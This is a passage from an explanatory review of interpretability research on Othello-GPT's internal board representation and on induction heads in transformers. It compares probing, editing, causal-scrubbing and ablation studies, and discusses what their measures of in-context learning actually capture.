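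The network might still hold a second copy of the board in some other form. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Their linear probes read the board from the end of layer 5 with 99.4 per cent accuracy. They then deleted the probes' directions from the activations and trained new linear probes on what remained. The new probes were 33 per cent accurate, which the team took as chance for three categories and as proof that the representation is unique. That figure is oddly low, because a probe that always guessed "empty" would be right nearly half the time unless the team had weighted the categories equally. The test makes a second linear copy unlikely, but it can't rule out a nonlinear one.

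Linear directions also helped Lee trace where the network computes parts of the board state. A tile is empty until someone plays on it, so the network can find the empty tiles just by collecting the moves played so far, which the first layer's attention heads do. A probe told empty tiles from filled ones with 76.8 per cent accuracy before those heads acted and 98.9 per cent afterwards. Working out who owns each disc is much harder, and the accuracy of the "mine" and "yours" probes kept rising until the seventh layer.

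Lee also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting such a direction changed the model's predictions, but it worked less well than editing the model's representation of the board. The subtraction left 0.49 errors per position, compared with 1.69 without an edit.

### Where the network has the board but doesn't use it

Hazineh and colleagues used smaller networks to distinguish whether probes can read the board from whether the network uses it. Their smallest network had one layer and one attention head, and about 95 per cent of its predicted moves were legal. Linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where their accuracy was 91 per cent. When the team edited the internal representation of the board, the predictions changed to match in a network with four layers and one head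 per layer, but not in one-layer networks.

This is a clear case of a probe finding information that a network doesn't use, probably because the network has only one layer. After that layer, the only remaining step is the final matrix that turns activations into logits. A single matrix can't combine the several conditions needed to check whether a move traps a line of discs, so a board that is complete only at that point comes too late to be useful.

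The same problem appeared in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, where edits had no visible effect although probe accuracy was close to its peak. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggested that late in the game, when few continuations remain, the network might rely instead on "surface statistics", meaning correlations between moves that don't depend on the position.

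Nanda and colleagues found some support for that suggestion. They checked at each layer whether the probes had the whole board right and whether the network's provisional predictions were already legal. From about move 30, the predictions often became legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes got the whole board right, and this happened more often towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when they required the probes to get only 90 per cent of the board right, or only the tiles that make each move legal. This may be because most empty tiles are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler test may be enough.

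In 1,000 positions from after move 30, however, adding directions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network still uses the board late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues had edited one layer at a time, whereas this test edited more layers, and Li's example shows that a later layer can undo a single edit. This difference may explain why the two teams disagree about late positions. Nanda and colleagues proposed that several circuits predict moves in parallel and that the board is only one of the sources they use.

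### Seven language models and "99 per cent"

The work described so far used small networks of one design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello games, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. With the full set of synthetic games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so Othello-GPT is not the only model that can learn legal play from move lists. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. Training the models on ordinary text first usually made no difference or made them slightly worse.

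Yuan and Søgaard made a larger claim as well. They reported that all the models achieve "up to 99% accuracy in *unsupervised* grounding" and called this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. A reader might take that to mean that the models' internal boards are 99 per cent correct, but the measurement was of something else:

1. They took the final-layer activations of two models trained on Othello.
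2. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. A second network tried to tell the mapped activations from the real ones, and training adjusted the map to fool it.
3. They refined the map and reported the average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations.

"Unsupervised" means that the training used no matched pairs of positions. The calculation never uses the true board, so the score measures how similar two models are, regardless of whether either represents the position correctly. The highest score in the results table is 97.2 per cent, for Bart and Mistral on synthetic games, and the lowest on those games is 72.6 per cent.

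The models in that comparison had trained on only 20,000 synthetic games. Bart's top move was illegal 31.7 per cent of the time and Mistral's 34.4 per cent, yet the pair scored 97 per cent. When the team did supply matched positions, the same pair scored only 79.1 per cent. This lower score is hard to explain if the measure captures how well the models agree about a given position.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' vectors for different tiles. In the examples they plotted, the vector closest to a predicted tile's vector was that of a neighbouring tile. This suggests that the models learn something of the board's layout. But representing which tiles are neighbours is much less than representing who owns the discs on them, so the probes and edits on Othello-GPT remain better evidence that a network tracks the position.

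### Many local rules

Reading and editing the board doesn't reveal how the network computes it. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't update the board move by move, as a person would, because it would need a layer for every move, up to 60, and it has only eight.

In 2024, four researchers posted an interim account of what the network does instead. They found many rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in an early layer fires when a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". That is often correct, but when one of those discs belongs to the player to move, other rules have to correct the error in later layers. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned a bag of heuristics, much like the one Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic in language models. They could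 not rule out that it had also learned a more compact algorithm.

Two of the four later joined Singh and colleagues, who automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each MLP neuron. Each tree was a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the state of the tiles, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of those neurons detect that a particular move is legal along a particular line. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced such neurons with their trees, layer by layer, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

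A finer test shows that the explanation is only partial. A move can be legal because of a diagonal or because of a row. For each tile, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that their trees linked to one of these patterns, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other one did.

| Effect on the legal move | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
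| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases where probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Share of cases where it fell below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The neurons favour the patterns that the trees assign to them. On average, the drop in a move's probability was only about twice as large for those patterns, and in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. The five- to tenfold effect reported in the paper's abstract refers to how often the probability collapsed on tiles away from the centre. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model also uses other mechanisms, citing circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next, which rules about single positions can't describe.

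Defenders of the world-model view reply to the heuristics finding that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also consists of local checks, such as whether a line of opposing discs ends in one of the player's own. If all the checks ran at once, as they must in a network with few layers, the program would look like a set of separate rules. This reply is reasonable for the neurons that detect legal lines, since those lines are the rules of Othello, but it is weaker for the neuron at A4, whose rule is only usually true. Examining the network's errors could distinguish between the two views. If the network relies on rules of thumb, its rare illegal predictions should cluster in positions where several of those rules fail together.

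### Two tests of a coherent game

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect Four to show that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of understanding a game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 high, and the game ends only when every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

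They proposed two tests that a program of this kind would fail. Both tests use whole continuations of a game and treat a model as accepting a move if it gives the move a probability of at least 1 per cent.

The compression test uses two different openings that lead to the same board. A model that tracks the board should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the model accepted after one opening and counted a failure if the model rejected any of them after the other.

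The distinction test uses two different boards. Some continuations are legal from one board but illegal from the other, and the model should identify the same ones. Precision is the share of continuations identified by the model that actually distinguish the boards, and recall is the share of all distinguishing continuations that the model identifies.

Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on the two networks that Li and colleagues had released. They also had each network play out games in which they replaced some of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random.

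| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Games without an illegal move when 10% of moves are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | not tested |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

In their abstract, Vafa and colleagues call the world models they tested "far less coherent than they appear". For Othello, that description fits only the network trained on championship games. The network trained on synthetic games, which researchers have used in nearly all the interpretability work, had a close to perfect score. It also made only legal moves in 97 per cent of games when Vafa and colleagues replaced half of its moves with the legal moves it had ranked lowest.

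Some of the championship network's failure may come from the test. That network learned from experts, who avoid most legal moves, so it may assign a bad but legal move a probability below 1 per cent. Two openings that reach the same board may also suggest different players, in which case the network could reasonably predict different moves. Li and colleagues had found a related difference in which tiles influenced each prediction. In the synthetic network, these were almost exactly the tiles that made the move legal, while in the championship network many others mattered too. But a preference for good moves doesn't explain why a third of the championship network's games contained an illegal move when Vafa and colleagues replaced one move in a hundred.

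Differences in the amount and variety of training data probably explain much of the gap, since the championship network was trained on far fewer games, with few of the strange positions that random play produces. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The model trained on random routes did best, and a linear probe could read its current location 99 per cent of the time, but the model still failed the compression test for half of the locations. A probe can therefore read the state from a model whose predictions are inconsistent.

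*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper from Vafa's group, tests how models extrapolate from a few examples, on the premise that this reveals their assumptions. A model that relies on the Othello board should treat two positions as similar when their boards are similar. The Othello models instead tended to treat positions as similar when they allowed the same legal next moves, even if the boards differed.

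The synthetic network's good results still stand. To pass the distinction test, a network must distinguish boards by continuations several moves long, so it has to keep more than the list of currently legal moves. The newer result suggests that this information has less influence when a model learns something new. That is understandable in a network trained only to predict the next move, but it is a reason to doubt that such a network would apply its board to other tasks.

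### What people mean by a world model

The claim that Othello-GPT has a world model is often quite modest. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on several variants of the rules, reports that recent work has converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. This representation doesn't have to include a procedure for simulating what happens next. *From Tokens to States* (2026) uses the term in a similar way, and calls Othello-GPT the "cleanest" demonstration of a world model inside a language model because linear probes read the board with over 99 per cent accuracy.

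On that definition the matter is settled, and it was nearly settled in 2022. But the definition equates having a world model with having a readable board. Hazineh's one-layer networks would come close to qualifying, even though the board that could be read quite well from them had no effect on their moves. Researchers who doubt that language models understand their subject usually also want to know whether the model's behaviour is consistent with a single set of rules, including in situations unlike its training data.

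The better defence of Othello-GPT is its behaviour. The synthetic network responds correctly to boards that no game could produce, treats different routes to the same position alike, and copes with moves it would not have chosen. It does this using partly unreliable rules, so such rules seem compatible with a coherent model of the game as Vafa and colleagues defined it. Othello is a favourable case, however, because the rules are fixed, there are only 60 possible moves, and the network trained on 20 million random games. The championship network, which trained on less varied data, does much worse. Researchers have since used Othello models to test other interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, because the true board is always available for comparison.

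The claims that the board can be read from Othello-GPT's activations and that the network uses this information have held up. Later work has overturned the claim that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. Tests have so far supported the stronger claim of a coherent model of the game only for the network trained on random games.

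## Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads occur in ordinary language models, so researchers can't check claims about them against a known answer, as they can check claims about Othello-GPT against a real board. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) described induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then claimed that they form in transformers of every size with more than one layer. It also proposed that they might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, which is a model's improvement from material in the prompt.

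Outside researchers have found induction heads in many other models, although the circuit is messier than first described. They disagree about how much in-context learning the heads explain, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

### How two heads continue a repeated name

Suppose a model has to continue the text "Ada Marlowe paid and then Ada", in which each word is one token. "Marlowe" is a good guess, but if the name never appeared in the training data, the model can't have learned it there. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to predict "Marlowe".

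The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the token just before it and writes that token into the residual stream as a mark. The position of "Marlowe" then holds both "Marlowe" and the mark "Ada". At the end of the text, the induction head, in the later layer, compares the current token, "Ada", with the mark at every position.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match "Ada"? |
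|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none | No |
| 2 | Marlowe | Ada | Yes |
| 3 | paid | Marlowe | No |
| 4 | and | paid | No |
| 5 | then | and | No |
| 6 | Ada | then | No |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the logit of "Marlowe". If tⱼ is the token at position j, the head at position i attends to j when

tᵢ = tⱼ₋₁

and adds to the logit of tⱼ. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it works on random strings as well as on names.

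A single layer can't do this. A head attends by comparing what two positions hold, and until the previous-token head acts, position 2 holds only "Marlowe", with nothing to connect it to "Ada". This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones. They could also see the circuit in the weights. One product of weight matrices compared the current token with the token before each earlier position. Another had mostly positive eigenvalues, which means roughly that each token raises its own logit, as a copying head requires.

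GPT-2 seems to have a second way of getting the same result. In Olsson and colleagues' account, an earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position number, 1, to the current position. The induction head then adds one to that number and attends to position 2. A researcher who looked only at where the induction head attends couldn't distinguish the two circuits.

### The score that stands in for the circuit

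Olsson and colleagues couldn't trace the circuit through the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. They gave a model a string of random tokens and then the same string again. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). In normal text, a head might attend to the right word simply because it fits the sentence, and random tokens rule that out.

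Many later studies measure only the attention. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used 50 random tokens repeated four times. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used two copies of a 50-token string and computed

induction score = average attention from token i of the second copy to token i + 1 of the first

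A head with a prefix-matching score of 0.9 puts 90 per cent of its attention on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but the score doesn't measure what the head does with the token it finds. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that only an analysis of the mechanism could confirm that a head is a true induction head, but argue that prefix matching is good enough for their purpose.

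Olsson and colleagues had already found that some heads in their models with more than 16 layers scored well on prefix matching but had a negative copying score, so they made the matching token less likely. A test of attention alone would count these as induction heads. In most of the ablation studies below, "induction heads" means heads with the prefix-matching attention pattern, whether or not they copy.

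### The case that they drive in-context learning

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss at two places in a text:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A more negative score means the extra context helped more. The researchers computed the score for 34 transformers at different stages of training and ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations.

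In-context learning improved abruptly during training. The gap between the loss at token 50 and the loss at token 500 was under 0.15 before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, when the training loss also showed a visible bump. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show this improvement.

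During this window, the models' predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed as induction would suggest. The models got better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

This timing is only a correlation. As Olsson and colleagues pointed out, the models may have learned at that stage to combine layers in general, which could have produced induction heads and other useful circuits together. They therefore changed the architecture so that even one layer could do induction. Each position j in a text has a key, kⱼ, which other positions compare with what they are looking for. The new design blended it with its neighbour's:

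new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The blend gives every position some information about the token before it, which a previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This makes it much less likely that the timing was a coincidence, though the change might also have helped circuits other than induction.

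The ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of the improvement between tokens 50 and 500 came from the induction heads. The result was harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, because an MLP can respond to removing a head in ways that have little to do with the head's normal role. Olsson and colleagues did not run these ablations on their full-scale models.

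The team gave examples from the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. One head with a high prefix-matching score also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped to sort pairs of words into four classes, such as month and animal ("June lion: 0") or colour and fruit ("blue pear: 3"), and put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the correct class. These heads seem to match similar items as well as identical ones, which induction heads would have to do to explain much of what large models learn from a prompt. But the team gave only a few examples and chose them by hand.

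Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They called the evidence for large models circumstantial and warned that other circuits, which small models lack the capacity for, might account for more of the in-context learning there. They also thought it was easier to defend the claim that induction heads dominate in-context learning when the heads first form than at the end of training. Later papers often cite the claim without these limits.

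Readers should have been more worried that, after the abrupt improvement, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models are far better at learning tasks from a prompt, so the score misses much of that difference.

### Testing the circuit piece by piece

Two outsiders published replications alongside the original paper, at its authors' invitation. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the paper's behavioural definition of induction heads to the publicly available models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and found likely induction heads from the middle layers onwards. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research studied two-layer models without MLPs. He replaced the heads' attention with idealised patterns and measured how much of the performance lost by removing a head each pattern restored. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to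 the previous token restored 99 per cent. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token of the text restored about 65 per cent, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row restored another 10.

Redwood Research then tested the whole route that information takes through the circuit, using the method it introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*. The method turns a hypothesis about a network into a set of swaps. If the hypothesis implies that an input to a component doesn't matter, the researcher replaces that input with its counterpart from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

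*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied this to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head, and tested them only after tokens for which induction is often useful. The model's loss there was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text, and this gap of 0.053 was what a hypothesis had to explain. For a loss of L after the swaps,

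share recovered = (0.213 − L) ÷ 0.053

The simplest hypothesis was the two-head account, in which the induction head's query (what it searches for) and values (what it copies) come only from the tokens themselves, and its keys (what it compares the query with) come only from the previous-token head. Redwood tested these three claims separately and then together, and then relaxed the hypothesis in stages.

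| What the hypothesis lets the induction heads use | Query | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads at the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the token before those, for the query and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also everything that four of the first-layer heads do | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
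| As in the third row, with a simplified account of three heads in the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

(The write-up's introduction gives 89 per cent for the refined hypothesis, which matches none of these results.)

The two-head account explained the query least well. It assumes that an induction head looks only for the current token, but restricting the query to that token lost half of the effect. Part of the missing information comes from the tokens just before it. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so after "Mrs. Durs" both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, and a match of two tokens is stronger evidence for "ley" than a match of one. Another part comes from three first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Because the copies are identical, this has almost the same effect as attending to the current token itself. The last row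 of the table treats these heads that way, which makes it more informative than the row above it despite its lower score.

The induction heads learned to read their inputs after all the first-layer heads had altered them, and the test removed most of those alterations. The induction heads may therefore have failed to recognise the right token even where their rule was still induction, so the 35 per cent doesn't mean that they do induction about a third of the time. Redwood called the simplest account "quite incorrect" for these heads, which is fair as a verdict on the route. The figure didn't surprise the researchers, and some of the original paper's authors guessed it roughly right when asked beforehand.

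### Whether the heads exist as described

Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated what such figures mean in the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Nanda offered induction heads as evidence that models have structure people can understand. The sceptical side, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, replied that induction heads don't exist, if the name means that induction is a good explanation of what those heads do.

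The sceptics first suggested that induction might explain less than 1 per cent of what these heads do. Nanda asked whether they meant replacing the heads with a short program for strict induction and measuring how much of the loss was recovered. For that test, the sceptics estimated in conversation that the figure was about 10 to 20 per cent, which they thought agreed with Redwood's results. This is lower than both published figures, 35 per cent for the two-head account and 65 per cent for Scherlis's exact matches, but the tests differ. Scherlis changed only where the head attended and left its copying unchanged, whereas a program would have to replace the copying too.

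Nanda conceded that he didn't necessarily believe that any head does only induction, or that the mechanism is clean. He said Elhage and colleagues had shown that one term in the multiplied-out weights performs induction, but not that the other terms do nothing. He also expected many variants, such as heads that match longer strings or choose between two earlier continuations. He still maintained that some heads are clearly induction-like and others clearly aren't, and that the pattern recurs across models.

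The remaining disagreement was about how complete an explanation has to be. The sceptics wanted explanations to be about 99 per cent complete. They estimated that an explanation covering less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, so it could miss everything that makes GPT-4 more worrying. Nanda's best example at the time was an explanation of a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of words already in the text. It accounted for 77 per cent of the head's effect, or 30 to 40 per cent in a more specific version. He thought 99 per cent was unrealistic, partly because replacing any part of a network disturbs the rest, which makes an explanation look worse than it is.

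The sceptics' standard is reasonable for certifying that a model is safe, but it is stricter than Olsson and colleagues' claim requires. They defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens and never said that the heads do nothing else. Heads that meet this definition exist, and neither side of the dialogue disputed that.

### Several heads that add up

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found more heads involved than the single previous-token head and single induction head that the word "circuit" suggests. (This is a different team from the one that studied Othello neurons.) They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on short sequences of images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled characters, followed by another example of one of them, which the network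 had to label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to take the answer from the sequence itself.

The network stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy for a while, choosing at random between the two labels in its context. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer behaved somewhat like induction heads, and one was much stronger than the rest.

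Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference. Accuracy fell only to about 98 per cent when Singh and colleagues removed the strongest head, and to about the same level when they removed the other seven instead. The weaker heads together could therefore replace the strongest one. Researchers who removed only one head at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much. Redwood had met a similar problem with a backup head in GPT-2 Small, but here the heads were all contributing before any were removed.

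The extra heads weren't necessary for learning the task, since networks with only one working second-layer head throughout training reached the same near-perfect performance, though more slowly. The first layer also had redundancy, with three previous-token heads that each fed several induction heads. In a network like this, a diagram with one head per layer represents work shared by a group of heads.

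The timing of these heads varies less than their wiring. Trott found that previous-token attention emerges after about 1,000 training steps in Pythia models with different seeds and sizes. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven models from the same family, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000. By then the models have trained on about two billion tokens, which is close to the window that Olsson and colleagues reported for Anthropic's models. The match is approximate because Yin and Steinhardt had only eight snapshots of each model's training, but the two halves of the circuit seem to form at about the same time.

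### Removing induction heads from larger models

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for large models, and their score didn't measure whether a model could learn a task from examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning. Crosbie and Shutova addressed both gaps using Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In each model they took the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average output. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads, taking as many from each layer as in the main test.

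Some tasks used strings of letters. The model saw examples labelled "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as X H X H, or "Bar" if they were random, then had to label a new string. Other tasks used pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. In the two-label version, no example shared a word with the question, so the model couldn't just look up the same fruit. For instance, "mango monkey" could not appear before "mango shark". The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 10 examples, or 20 for tasks with four labels.

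| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, recursive letters | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
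| InternLM, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

With two labels, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Removing about 30 of Llama's 1,024 heads therefore left it with almost no ability to learn the letter patterns, while removing as many random heads lowered its accuracy by 7 to 12 points. These are large effects, and the control for layers rules out the simplest objection, that removing any heads from the middle of the network would do similar damage.

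Crosbie and Shutova also measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy on standard language tasks, compared with no examples. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, removing the 1 per cent of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8 per cent, against 11.8 per cent for random heads. On a sentiment task it cut the benefit by 113 per cent, so the examples slightly reduced accuracy. Other results were less consistent. Removing Llama's induction heads had no special effect on a hate-speech task. In InternLM, removing 3 per cent of heads at random cut the benefit on one task more than removing induction heads did, partly because the random removal improved accuracy without examples.

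In a further experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would need, from each token to the tokens that had followed similar ones. With 1 per cent of heads blocked, Llama's accuracy on repeated letters fell to 65.3 per cent, close to the effect of removing them. In InternLM, blocking did more damage than removal. With 3 per cent of heads blocked, accuracy fell to 61.2 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent when they were removed. They took this as evidence that the heads depend on the induction pattern. Blocking may also do more damage because a blocked head still attends to other tokens and passes on misleading information, whereas a head set to its average adds nothing specific to the input. On the letter tasks, the block also covered the labels of all the earlier examples, which would impair any head that learns from examples, whether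 or not it does induction.

Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of learning from examples. They added that their method couldn't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

### Function-vector heads

In separate papers, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues had already reported that some heads carry a compact summary of the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers can average each of these heads' outputs over many prompts that demonstrate the task, add the averages together, and insert the sum into the model while it processes a prompt with no useful examples. The model then gives opposites. The inserted sum is called a function vector, and the heads that produce it are called function-vector heads. Unlike induction heads, which copy a particular token from the prompt, function-vector heads pass on what kind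 of answer the prompt calls for.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. To find function-vector heads, they first spoiled the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts:

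function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function-vector scores. In the others, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But in most models the typical function-vector head ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores is therefore likely to remove some that also carry function vectors.

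In their main test, Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples each, that they had not used to find the heads. They removed the top heads by each score, from 1 to 20 per cent of the model's heads. Both kinds of removal hurt accuracy more than random removal did, and removing function-vector heads hurt more. To control for overlap, they repeated the experiment but spared the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did serious harm. The difference grew with model size, and the two kinds were about equally important only in the smallest model.

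This seriously challenges the conclusion Crosbie and Shutova drew a year earlier. They matched their random heads by layer but not by function-vector score, so part of the effect they measured could have come from heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt think this happened in earlier ablation studies generally.

Their own comparison isn't quite even, though. A head gets a high function-vector score by improving a model's answers on prompts with examples, which is nearly what the main test measures, while it gets a high induction score for its attention pattern on random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing prevents direct leakage but doesn't remove this difference.

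The two studies also used different tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the answer was always a label already used in the examples, so a head could copy it. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from the function-vector literature, which includes tasks such as giving a word's opposite, where the answer is usually a new word that can't be copied. Induction heads may therefore matter more for classifying inputs than for carrying out an operation on them. Running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks on the same models, with the main function-vector heads left intact, would show how much of the disagreement comes from overlap between the two kinds of heads and how much from the choice of tasks.

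The way the heads develop during training suggests a closer connection between induction heads and function-vector heads than the ablations do. In the Pythia models, function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, long after induction heads. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector head turn into an induction head. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to improve when induction heads formed and kept rising for the rest of training.

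Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that some heads first learn induction, which is easier, and later replace it with a better mechanism. This would reconcile the later ablations with the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed, because induction heads could start in-context learning without being responsible for most of it in the finished model. Alternatively, these heads may do several things at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt object that function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a great deal. To test their explanation directly, they suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

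### Why the measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also repeated their ablations with Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, on 10,000 ordinary texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the result was reversed, with removing induction heads affecting this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the strong effect Olsson and colleagues saw in small models, but that effect was clearest in models without MLPs, and Yin and Steinhardt again excluded from each ablation the heads that scored highest on the other mechanism.

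| Measure of in-context learning | Who used it for ablations | Effect of removing induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at token 500 compared with token 50 | Olsson and colleagues | Removes nearly all the improvement in small models without MLPs |
| The same | Yin and Steinhardt | More than removing function-vector heads above 345 million parameters |
| Accuracy with examples, answers among the labels shown | Crosbie and Shutova | Large, but with no control for function-vector heads |
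| Accuracy with examples, 19 tasks | Yin and Steinhardt | About the same as removing random heads above a billion parameters, with function-vector heads spared |

The difference in loss reflects anything that makes later text easier to predict. Names and phrases come up again between the 50th and the 500th token of a story or a web page, and an induction head is well suited to completing them. Few ordinary texts contain a series of worked examples followed by a question, so a head that helps only with such texts would barely affect the average.

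The two measures also cover different stretches of text. A prompt with ten pairs of words may be under a hundred tokens long, so a model could learn most of the task near the start of the range that Olsson's measure covers. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. The measure subtracts that advantage, which helps explain why a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one got the same score.

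Olsson and colleagues reported that removing heads other than induction heads often improved the in-context learning score in their small models without MLPs. They suggested that a damaged model is worse at predicting words from general knowledge, which leaves more for the context to contribute. A model can therefore look better at in-context learning because it has lost general knowledge.

Accuracy on example tasks avoids these problems but depends on which tasks the researcher picks. For example, results can differ between copying a label and producing a new word. Olsson and colleagues chose their measure to avoid that dependence and noted that it couldn't isolate particular abilities. Both choices are defensible, but many readers of the 2022 paper mistakenly treated evidence about one measure as evidence about the other. This mistake was less common in the paper itself, which stated its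 definition clearly.

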